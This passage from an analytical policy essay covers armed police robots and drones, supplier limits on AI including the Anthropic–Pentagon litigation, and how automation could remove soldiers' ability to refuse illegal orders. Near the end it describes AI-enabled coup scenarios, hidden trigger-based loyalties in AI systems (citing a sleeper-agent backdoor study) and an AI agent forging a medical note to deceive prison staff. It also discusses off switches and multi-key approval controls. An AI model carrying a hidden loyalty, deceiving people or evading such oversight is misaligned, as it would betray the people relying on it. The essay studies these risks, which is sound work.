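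Clause (e) would have barred the Dallas police from killing Johnson with explosives. But it allows police to destroy property when life is at risk, and a wall is still property when a gunman is behind it. The regulations should specify whether police may blow up a wall when they know someone is next to it. The bill also makes no exception for the sieges that concerned Newsom. The tear gas and the pinning in Lubbock would both have been illegal in Massachusetts.

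The exception for training appears to contain a drafting mistake. It refers to the clause on destroying property and to itself, but omits bomb disposal, the most common reason police own such robots.

The warrant clause adds little to existing law because it applies only where police would already need a warrant. According to the ACLU of Massachusetts, an earlier version required a warrant for a robot to enter private property, except in emergencies. The quarterly reports must give the target, purpose and legal basis of each use, but they do not have to record whether anyone was hurt.

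#### After the session ended

The Senate did not vote on the bill before formal sessions ended on 31 July. On 2 September, LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *MA H5444* (2026), still listed the bill's 21 May referral to the Senate's budget committee as the last action. There is no sign that the bill had become law by early December. Legislators can still pass bills in informal sessions, but a single member's objection can block one, and unfinished bills expire in early January 2027. The previous version, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2024), expired in a House committee.

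Mintz suggested that lawmakers might instead add the ban to a large economic development bill. The Massachusetts Senate announced on 23 July that it had passed its version of the bill, with new AI safety rules (*Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI*, 2026). It is unclear whether either chamber added the robot ban.

### A moratorium or a ban

In the United States, *Garner* and *Graham* apply to police force by robot, and a 2018 federal law prohibits flying a drone with a dangerous weapon unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises it. But that law doesn't cover ground robots, the FAA doesn't regulate flights inside buildings, and pepper gel may not count as a dangerous weapon. Few state or city laws fill these gaps. EFF's *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, 2026) slightly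 overstates the problem when it says many American lawmakers and residents are realising that no laws protect them from police enforcement by armed drones and robots.

*Police Robots*, a policy framework from the Policing Project at New York University's law school, recommends a moratorium under which police could not arm a robot for use against people, use one in a way reasonably likely to injure someone, or use one to threaten someone physically. Police also could not use a robot to touch people or block their way without consent, except during a rescue or to keep them away from a hazard.

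The Policing Project considers armed robots too risky for now because police oversight is weak and the law often shields officers from liability. It adds that researchers know too little about how such robots affect people. It suggests that a moratorium could last until a task force has studied the available products, public opinion and possible safeguards, including whether to remove immunity for reckless or negligent injuries. A moratorium would make it easier to change course if the evidence turned out to favour armed robots, but the task force could learn little about their real use in the meantime and would have to rely on simulations and the experience of other countries.

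EFF wants a permanent ban on armed robots. In June 2026 it said that an effective policy must cover both drones and ground robots and prohibit all bodily harm, including harm from pepper spray, tasers, rubber bullets and ramming. It also said that cities and states should not buy armed machines. North Dakota shows why prohibiting all bodily harm matters. A 2015 bill there began as a ban on armed police drones, but lawmakers narrowed it to lethal weapons after police lobbying, which left police free to arm drones with less-lethal ones.

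New York City shows why a ban on arming police robots should also name drones. Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) praised as a model for other places a city council proposal to stop police from arming robots. In April 2026, council member Jennifer Gutierrez planned a similar bill that would not apply to drones, according to CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*. The police department's own policy already forbids arming robots, so the bill would mainly stop a future police commissioner from changing that policy.

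Other proposals differ on whether to exempt police. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* describes a New York State bill that exempted police and a Montana bill that would have covered them.

#### The police case

Police and their supporters argue that a robot gives officers time. An officer at a door may have to shoot at the first sudden movement, while one watching through a robot's camera can wait, talk or use gas. If police use a less-lethal robot instead of a gun at a siege, both the suspect and the officers may survive. Supporters of lethal robots usually cite an active shooter whom nobody can approach safely, and often add that they have no current plans to arm a robot.

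The argument for less-lethal robots is the stronger of the two. American police often face barricaded suspects, while the Policing Project knew of no lethal use of a robot by US police after Dallas. But less-lethal robots save lives only if police use them where they would otherwise have fired guns. If police also use them where they would have kept talking, total force could rise. A department could check this by recording, before each use, what its officers would have done without the robot. Supporters of armed robots also have reason to want rules, because an accident with an unregulated one could turn the public against the unarmed robots that search collapsed buildings.

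### Private guards

Private guards in the United States, like anyone else, may defend themselves or others against an imminent attack, but may use deadly force only against a threat of death or serious injury. They may use moderate force to protect property, usually after asking the intruder to leave. Many states also let shops briefly detain suspected thieves.

In the warehouse yard, the guard at the screen is in no danger from the man who climbs the fence, and at night there may be nobody else to defend. Protecting property would then be the only justification for releasing the pepper gel, and it permits less force than any other. The robot should at least tell the man to leave and give him time to go.

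Courts have already ruled on unattended weapons on private land. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), an Iowa couple had rigged a shotgun to fire when someone opened a bedroom door in their empty farmhouse. It badly injured the leg of a man who had come to steal old bottles. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld his $30,000 award because owners may not do with a device what they could not lawfully do in person. A person in the bedroom could have seen that the man threatened no one's life, which the shotgun had no way to detect.

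The Model Penal Code, a template that many states have drawn on, lets owners protect property with a device only if it is not designed to cause death or serious injury and does not create a substantial risk of either. Using the device must also be reasonable, and the owner must take care to warn likely intruders unless the device is of a customary kind. Barbed wire usually meets these conditions. A robot that automatically sprays pepper gel might meet the first, but it is not customary, so the owner would need clear signs, and a court could still find it unreasonable to spray a teenager who had climbed in to fetch a ball. In Britain, the owner would need special permission just to have the gel, because firearms law treats pepper spray as a prohibited weapon.

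### Schools

Public schools are part of the state, so the Constitution limits what their staff can do. In *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment covers searches by school officials. Lower courts disagree about whether the same amendment or the looser due-process standard applies when staff use force. State laws commonly let teachers use reasonable force to protect pupils, which would cover tackling a gunman.

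The authority of a company pilot in another state is less clear. The pilot may defend pupils from an imminent attack, as any bystander may, but has no police powers and generally cannot get them through a contract with the school. A court might treat the pilot as acting for the government, because the company does a public school's work, and the constitutional limits would then apply to the pilot too. No court appears to have decided this for a school drone.

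The rules for guns in schools are much more specific than those for armed drones. Florida requires school staff who volunteer as armed guardians to complete at least 144 hours of training under a sheriff. There seems to be no comparable public standard for a drone pilot who sprays or rams people, though the company can set its own.

### Gaps in guard licensing

Most US states license security guards, but they wrote the rules for guards who work on site. In California, for example, a guard must train in powers of arrest and use of force, and needs a separate permit to carry a gun or a baton. The rules generally do not specify whether a guard "carries" the weapon on a robot a mile away, or how many armed robots one guard may supervise. If a guard in Texas operates a robot in California, the company may need to ask both states which licence applies.

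A licensing agency can suspend a guard who sprays someone without good reason. If a robot sprays someone automatically, the agency may have no guard to suspend and would have to act against the security firm's licence instead. A warehouse that owns the robot and runs it with its own staff may not need such a licence.

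## Limits set by the companies that supply the systems

Companies that make weapons or cameras may limit their use where the law does not. A robot maker can refuse to sell to anyone who wants to mount a gun on its robots, and can do so years before a legislature acts. How well such a limit works depends on how much the supplier can still see and change after the customer has the system.

### What a supplier can control

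Some armies and intelligence agencies run software on isolated networks, which have no link to the internet or the supplier, so the supplier loses most of its control over the software.

| Means of control | Example | On the customer's isolated network |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a sale | A robot maker turns down a buyer who wants an armed robot | Works only before delivery, or when the customer wants a new version |
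| Contract terms | A clause forbids use against protesters | Still binding, but the supplier cannot see a breach |
| Usage policy | Every customer accepts a list of forbidden uses | The same as a contract term |
| Built-in limits | A language model's training makes it refuse some requests | Remain until the customer replaces, retrains or works around the product |
| Updates | The next version drops a face-search function | Change nothing until the customer installs them |
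| Cutting off a hosted service | The supplier closes the customer's account | Does not work, because the customer runs the system itself |

The US company Anthropic, which trains the Claude language models, has very little control over the versions it supplies to the Pentagon. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the arrangement, which the government did not dispute. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before anyone uses it. After that, Anthropic cannot read the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything. Only the contract bans certain uses, so if an officer broke the ban, Anthropic would probably learn of it from news reports.

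Limits built into a model apply wherever the model is used. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used an ordinary commercial version of Claude that refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this. Such limits can also fail to block a forbidden use, because the purpose of a request is often unclear from its wording. A prompt to summarise 500 phone records may look the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to American protesters.

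A supplier could keep more control through a remote link, but the link is also a security weakness. Anyone who takes over the supplier's account, bribes an employee or has legal power over the company might use the link to watch the customer or switch the system off. The link can also spread the supplier's mistakes. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. A customer can reduce these risks by opening the link only for agreed work, logging each session and testing updates on a spare machine first. An armed robot should also have an on-site stop control that works when the link is down.

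### Anthropic and the Pentagon

For about two years the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's limits. It gave the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

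In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on Claude and let the department and its contractors use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses for months. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

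Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The act lets the government direct private industry for national defence. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since they imply that the company is both a danger and indispensable.

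Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal determinations followed on 3 March under two statutes. On 4 March Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating.

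#### The injunction and the August ruling

Anthropic sued on 9 March in a California district court and in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 26 March the California judge, Rita Lin, issued a preliminary injunction that suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and one of the two formal designations. The injunction left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier by lawful means. The government appealed in April but did not ask for an emergency stay, and the two sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled in the other case.

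Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Hegseth had not explained which milder measures he had considered. The risk assessment should have come from the Pentagon's intelligence under secretary, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic. Lin rejected one claim, that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers.

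The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic's sworn evidence showed that the company had no such access, and the government produced no evidence to the contrary. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might instead poison a future version. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California answered that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it.

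#### The D.C. Circuit

In the second case, the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supply during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explain how the court reached a different result on largely the same facts.

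| Question | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Which law? | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can be a risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What must the risk be? | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | The same kinds of act, or to "otherwise manipulate" the product |
| Do Anthropic's limits count? | No, openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage | Yes, training a model to refuse tasks manipulates it, whatever the motive |
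| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did the procedural errors matter? | Yes | No, they were harmless |

Different statutes explain the differences between the two courts in the first four rows, but not in the fifth. There, the courts looked at the same events and disagreed about the government's motive, which is central to Anthropic's free speech claim.

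The September majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had noble intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority held that the law depends on what a supplier does to its product, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Most AI companies train their models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's reasoning the Pentagon could call almost any of them a supply chain risk if it decided that it needed what the model refuses to do.

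The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but Lin's injunction, now permanent, still blocks the broader measures. According to Mondaq, contractors do not have to remove anything until a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance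 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are little evidence for a forecast, and the court had not yet announced a decision.

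### Who should decide?

The Pentagon's best argument is that a software supplier should not forbid lawful uses, because it has no democratic authority to do so. Voters can remove a president, Congress can change the law and courts can enforce it, but none of them chose Anthropic's executives. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations.

The department also needs to know that its tools will work. An officer under fire can't call a company for permission. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for any exception to the two limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that Lin's ruling gives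 too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential system.

Finally, nobody can fully inspect a large language model. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The concern is legitimate, because no finite set of tests can rule out every hidden behaviour. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models, so this concern alone can't explain why the government singled out Anthropic.

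Anthropic argued first that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. US agencies have already bought location data that they would need a warrant to force companies to hand over, so "all lawful uses" could permit a good deal of surveillance.

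Anthropic said it accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that it had never objected to a particular operation. Michael pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in an operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The Pentagon and Anthropic were close on the narrow question of buying software, where each may refuse the other's terms. The Pentagon's argument about authority is strong enough to justify ending the contract, but it doesn't justify stopping an aircraft maker from using Claude in its payroll office. Anthropic's argument about reliability is stronger than its argument about values, because a supplier usually knows its product's faults better than the customer does. The reliability argument weakens as the models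 improve, though, and the Pentagon can run its own tests.

### What other AI companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. The wording OpenAI published lets the department use its models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This restriction adds little to the department's existing rules, because the Pentagon's directive does not ban weapons that choose their own targets. OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, which should offer some protection if the Pentagon loosens them.

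After criticism, OpenAI added that the department would not intentionally use its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. This is stricter than "all lawful purposes", although the word "intentionally" could excuse surveillance that happens as a by-product. OpenAI also said it would provide the models only through the cloud, with its own safety filters and with security-cleared staff involved. This would give it more technical control than Anthropic had, but under weaker written limits. In a leaked staff memo, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater", though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge.

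Google's terms appear even weaker, based on an April 2026 report in The Information. Its agreement for classified work reportedly allows any lawful government purpose. Under the agreement, the system "should not" be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful decisions. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted all lawful uses in February. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use services from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems.

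OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that they might think one military strike was good and another bad, but "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to a partial transcript that CNBC reviewed and Techdirt's *anthropic* page quotes. Anthropic also said it did not object to individual operations. The two companies differed mainly over whether a supplier should rule out whole categories of use in advance.

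### Earlier limits

#### Axon's ethics board

In May 2022, Axon's outside ethics board voted 8 to 4 against even a limited police trial of a drone carrying a taser. A few weeks later, after the school massacre in Uvalde, chief executive Rick Smith announced armed drones for schools anyway. Board members then resigned, and the public embarrassment apparently led Axon to halt the work, but members can use that kind of pressure only once.

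#### The robot makers' pledge

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, maker of the four-legged robot Spot, and five other companies promised not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They said they would review customers' plans "when possible" and explore technical features that could reduce the risk.

A pledge like this can't bind a customer who buys the robot secondhand or ignores the terms of sale. In 2023 US Marines tested a rocket launcher on a robot dog that the defence news site The War Zone identified as made by the Chinese company Unitree, one of the six signatories. The pledge also doesn't bind rivals that didn't sign it, such as Ghost Robotics, another American maker of robot dogs. A partner company had shown a Ghost Robotics robot with a rifle a year before the pledge.

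#### Google's weapons pledge

Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. After protests by its staff, it had just decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that led to the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon continued the programme with other suppliers, including Palantir. In February 2025 Google withdrew the promise. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. Their argument is reasonable, but people who had relied on the promise had no say in the decision to withdraw it.

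#### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. On 25 September Microsoft said it had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. It cited its rule against using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

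Microsoft could do this because it hosted the service. It said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's data, so even a host may not know how its service is being used until journalists report it. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's decision probably delayed the unit and deprived it of some useful tools, but may not have ended the surveillance.

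#### Skydio's change of course

Skydio sells drones to American police and armed forces. In 2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, retreated from the idea that the company should limit how customers use its drones. A police department's own policy may still forbid armed drones, but residents can no longer count on Skydio to rule them out.

### When company limits help

Companies have set limits where the law had gaps. Microsoft withdrew services from a surveillance programme that no court had stopped, and Axon halted work on a weapon that American law did not clearly forbid in schools. A supplier with many customers can also apply one limit in dozens of countries at once, which no national legislature can do.

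Companies can also use this power for purposes that the public would reject. In 2022 Musk refused to extend his Starlink satellite service to the coast of Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to use sea drones against the Russian fleet. He said that agreeing to Ukraine's request would have made his company complicit in a major act of war. People may admire one of the two refusals, Anthropic's or Musk's, and dislike the other, but in both cases a private executive made a decision about a war, and voters could not hold him accountable for it. A company could also refuse to serve a government because it disliked that government's tax policy.

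A supplier's limit also matters less when the customer can easily buy a similar system elsewhere. The Pentagon had eight other suppliers for its classified systems about two months after it broke with Anthropic. Replacing software still takes time, and the department gave itself about six months to remove Claude. During that period, a refusal by the only suitable supplier could make officials explain why they want the use it forbids. A limit is harder to avoid if several suppliers refuse together, though competition law may restrict what they can agree to.

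Refusing can be expensive. Anthropic told the court that the government's measures, if fully enforced, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Trade associations for other contractors said their members feared similar treatment. Harris and Cho describe a surge in public use of Claude after the dispute, so a refusal can also attract customers. A small drone maker that sells mainly to the army would not get a similar surge to offset its losses, and the September ruling weakens its position.

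Legislators can make a company's limit more durable by writing it into law. Boston Dynamics backed a Massachusetts bill against armed robots in 2023, a year after its pledge. Such a law would bind the company's competitors and its future managers, and elected representatives would have to defend the exceptions in public.

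## Why it matters whether those who carry out orders can refuse

A supplier's refusal often only delays a government that can buy a similar system elsewhere. The government's own soldiers and police are harder to replace. A ruler has needed many of them to cooperate in using force illegally, for example to clear peaceful protesters from a square or to stay in office after losing an election. Automated weapons could let a ruler do this with far fewer soldiers and police.

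### Fifty people or three

Suppose an illegal operation fails if any participant refuses. If each of *n* people independently complies with probability *p*, the chance that all of them comply is *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.95, fifty people all comply about 8% of the time, and three people about 86% of the time. A ruler who replaces fifty riflemen with three drone operators makes the operation about eleven times as likely to succeed, even if the operators are no more obedient than the riflemen.

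This example exaggerates the power of one refusal. If the operation needs only 45 of the fifty, the chance that enough of them comply is about 96%. If five soldiers fire over the heads of a crowd, the other 45 can still shoot into it. A single refusal matters most when it comes from someone hard to replace, such as the officer with the keys to the armoury.

Soldiers also do not decide independently. If each has a 95% chance of complying, but all fifty would make the same choice after hearing the same news, the chance that they all comply is still 95%, just as it would be with only three soldiers.

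### How soldiers decide whom to obey

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person has a reason to do what the others are doing. Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first* contrasts this with the ideas that the stronger side wins, as in a battle, or that the more popular side wins, as in an election. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that people on the ground struggle to tell whether a coup is succeeding, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

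Suppose a soldier expects to be punished twice as harshly for refusing orders if the ruler survives as for obeying them if the ruler falls. Obeying is then safer whenever the ruler's chance of survival is above one in three. A broadcast that raises soldiers' estimate of that chance from 30% to 40% could switch a whole regiment from refusing to obeying, without changing anyone's mind about whether the order is right.

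This is why plotters have often seized the main radio station. They want each unit to think almost all the others have joined. Danny Orbach's War on the Rocks review of the book compares this to surrounding a hesitant politician with people who tell him everyone else is voting their way.

If Singh is right that soldiers tend to join the side they expect to win, even a small automated force could decide a coup. A plotter could use a few hundred drones to take the broadcaster and the main bridges, because drones would follow orders whichever side seemed to be winning. Human units might then join because the outcome looked settled.

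### When forces refused and when they obeyed

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany, against the communist government. Several thousand armed police, soldiers and factory militiamen were waiting, though some militiamen had refused to turn up. The acting local party chief, Helmut Hackenberg, could not get a clear order from party leaders in Berlin and told his forces to hold back unless the marchers attacked them. The leaders called back to approve his decision only after the march had passed. The restraint was due partly to refusal in the ranks and partly to hesitation among those in charge, and the size of the crowd encouraged both.

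In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and planned an assault on the Russian parliament in Moscow, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. Members of Alpha, the KGB unit that was to lead the attack, refused to go ahead, and several senior commanders stalled. The hardliners had also failed to make their victory look certain. On the first evening, state television showed Yeltsin speaking from the top of a tank. The coup collapsed two days later.

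In 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead it against the protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing, but his refusal did not stop the crackdown. The authorities replaced him, sent his army in without him, and later imprisoned him. Troops killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. Under the UN principles on police use of force, adopted the following year, officers who refuse unlawful orders to use force should not face punishment, but a ruler who gives such orders is unlikely to respect that protection.

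*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. The nonviolent campaigns usually drew more people, which made soldiers and police more likely to defect, and campaigns that won defections succeeded much more often. Some of the causation probably runs the other way, because Singh's work implies that soldiers also defect when a campaign already looks likely to win. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that under 34% of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded, so governments had become better at surviving protest well before they had automated armies.

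### AI-enabled coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought describe three ways advanced AI could help a small group seize power.

A head of state could have military and government AI systems built to obey one person. This would need little secrecy, because officials could present each step as strengthening the chain of command. Once these systems did enough of the work, the leader could ignore the people who used to do it.

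An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty. A company executive, a rogue engineer or a foreign intelligence service could train it to behave normally until it receives a certain signal, and then to serve them. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations tested a simpler version of this. They trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. This suggests that ordinary testing could miss a hidden loyalty, though the researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, so the experiment does not show that anyone has done this to a military system.

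The third danger is exclusive access to the most capable systems. Planning a coup, breaking into an army's networks and designing weapons normally take many experts, any of whom might object or talk to a journalist. A few people with sole use of a sufficiently capable AI could do that work without them.

No coup of this kind is known to have happened, and the scenarios assume AI that can do much of the work of soldiers and officials. Today's drones still need people to charge, arm and repair them. Those people could refuse too, but a technician who charges the batteries may not know what the drones will be used for.

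In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that autocracies can only be so repressive because they need people to carry out their orders, and there is often a limit to how inhumane those people will be. He feared that with too few "fingers on the button," one person or a small group could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He had a stake in the question, since he was then negotiating with the Pentagon over whether it could use his company's models in autonomous weapons. He does not oppose these weapons altogether, because he thinks democracies may need them against autocracies. But he also lists democratic governments and AI companies among those who might abuse AI.

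### AI that refuses unlawful orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that governments use AI agents in high-stakes work only if developers have designed them to refuse illegal orders. They are mainly concerned with future agents that can do any computer task as well as a human expert. They contrast law-following AI with "AI henchmen", loyal agents that break the law when doing so helps their bosses. Fear of prison can deter a human official from violating someone's rights, but an AI henchman would have no such fear and would obey the law mainly to keep its boss out of trouble.

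O'Keefe and colleagues point out that language models can already read laws in ordinary language with some reliability. Earlier scholars often assumed that engineers would have to translate each law into computer code, which works badly for words such as "reasonable". O'Keefe and colleagues also expect future agents to keep up with changes in the law and consult lawyers in hard cases. A shorter version of the proposal, published in Lawfare, limits the required refusals to a core set of prohibitions, including those in constitutional and criminal law.

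In one of their examples, a prisoner who needs daily medicine to save his sight insults a guard, and an AI agent running the prison forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine. The pharmacy staff have no reason to refuse, because they think a doctor gave the order. Even conscientious staff are a poor safeguard if the system that instructs them can deceive them. A law-following agent would not forge the note.

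*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the proposal's technical problems alongside its legal basis. An agent might refuse illegal orders in tests but carry them out in use. Its owner might also retrain it. Even an agent that applies the law perfectly can be wrong about the facts. If an operator labels everyone in a square an armed insurgent, the software may classify an attack as lawful, while a soldier on the scene could see that the people are holding candles.

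If fifty drones run the same model, a flaw that makes one obey an illegal order could make all of them obey it, whereas fifty soldiers can each decide whether to refuse. Using models from several developers would reduce this risk, provided that the developers did not share the same training data or hidden loyalty.

A government could avoid these problems by not using AI agents at all. O'Keefe and colleagues take no firm position on such a ban, but they doubt it would be wise, because it would make public services less efficient, people may need trusted AI to monitor other AI systems, and rival states may use AI agents anyway. These are good reasons to let AI process benefit claims or inspect software, but much weaker reasons to put an armed drone over a demonstration.

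### Keys held by several people

A weapon could also require approval from several office-holders before it starts. Each would hold a separate cryptographic key, and the weapon's hardware would check for all the required keys before arming. For use inside the country, a legislature might give one key to the defence minister, one to a judge and one to an official chosen by the opposition.

In this hypothetical case, each key-holder has a 20% chance of approving an illegal order and a 95% chance of being available and approving a lawful, urgent one. They decide independently.

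| Approvals required | Illegal order goes ahead | Lawful order goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 20% | 95% |
| Any two of three | 10% | 99% |
| All three | 0.8% | 86% |

Requiring all three key-holders to approve an order gives the best protection against illegal orders but blocks about one lawful order in seven. Requiring any two of the three stops more illegal orders than relying on one person, and blocks fewer lawful ones. If the ruler appoints all three, however, each might approve an illegal order 95% of the time, and 86% of illegal orders would then get through even if all three had to approve. The ruler must therefore not be able to choose or dismiss most of the key-holders.

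A rule that requires more than one person to agree before force is used can exempt the person at the top. Two American officers must act together to launch a land-based nuclear missile, which stops a rogue officer from launching one alone. But the president can order a launch without anyone else's approval.

Amodei's later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests giving a court or a legal review panel an off switch for autonomous weapons, training the weapons to respond to legitimate oversight, or both. An off switch interferes less with lawful operations than a key that judges must turn before the weapons can start, but it protects people only if the judges learn of the operation in time. If drones can clear a square in twenty minutes, a court that hears about it after an hour can only stop the next attack.

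Keys and an off switch will not restrain a ruler who can order an engineer to remove them. Someone outside the ruler's control has to approve software updates and inspect the hardware, and the people who repair the weapons should not be able to bypass the keys or the off switch on their own.

### Divided forces and limits on automation

Governments could also divide automated weapons between agencies, so that no single commander controlled them all. Rulers have long kept rival forces to protect themselves from their own armies. Iran, for example, has the Revolutionary Guards beside its regular army. But this division doesn't protect the public from the ruler if both forces report to the same office. In a federal country, the regions could control some of the systems instead. Division also helps less if every agency buys the same software, because whoever controls that software could disable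 or direct all the forces at once. The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command would make division harder if it brought most automated weapons under one commander.

Another option is to cap the automated share of a force, but it is hard to decide what to count. An army with 90,000 soldiers and 10,000 drones is only 10% automated by number, but the drones might do most of the killing. A more useful limit would set a minimum number of people who must knowingly take part in a given operation, such as holding a capital's government district for a day. Inspectors could test this in exercises. Armies that face a heavily automated enemy will resist any cap that makes them lose battles.

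Limits on domestic use should weaken the military much less. Amodei accepts fully autonomous weapons for defence against foreign enemies but would ban their use at home, including by police. In the United States, such a ban would go further than the existing limits on soldiers enforcing the law. It would make an illegal order easier for everyone to recognise, which matters if soldiers coordinate in the way Singh describes. But it would not physically stop a ruler who was willing to break it, so it would also need keys or something similar to enforce it.

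### Are soldiers more lawful than machines?

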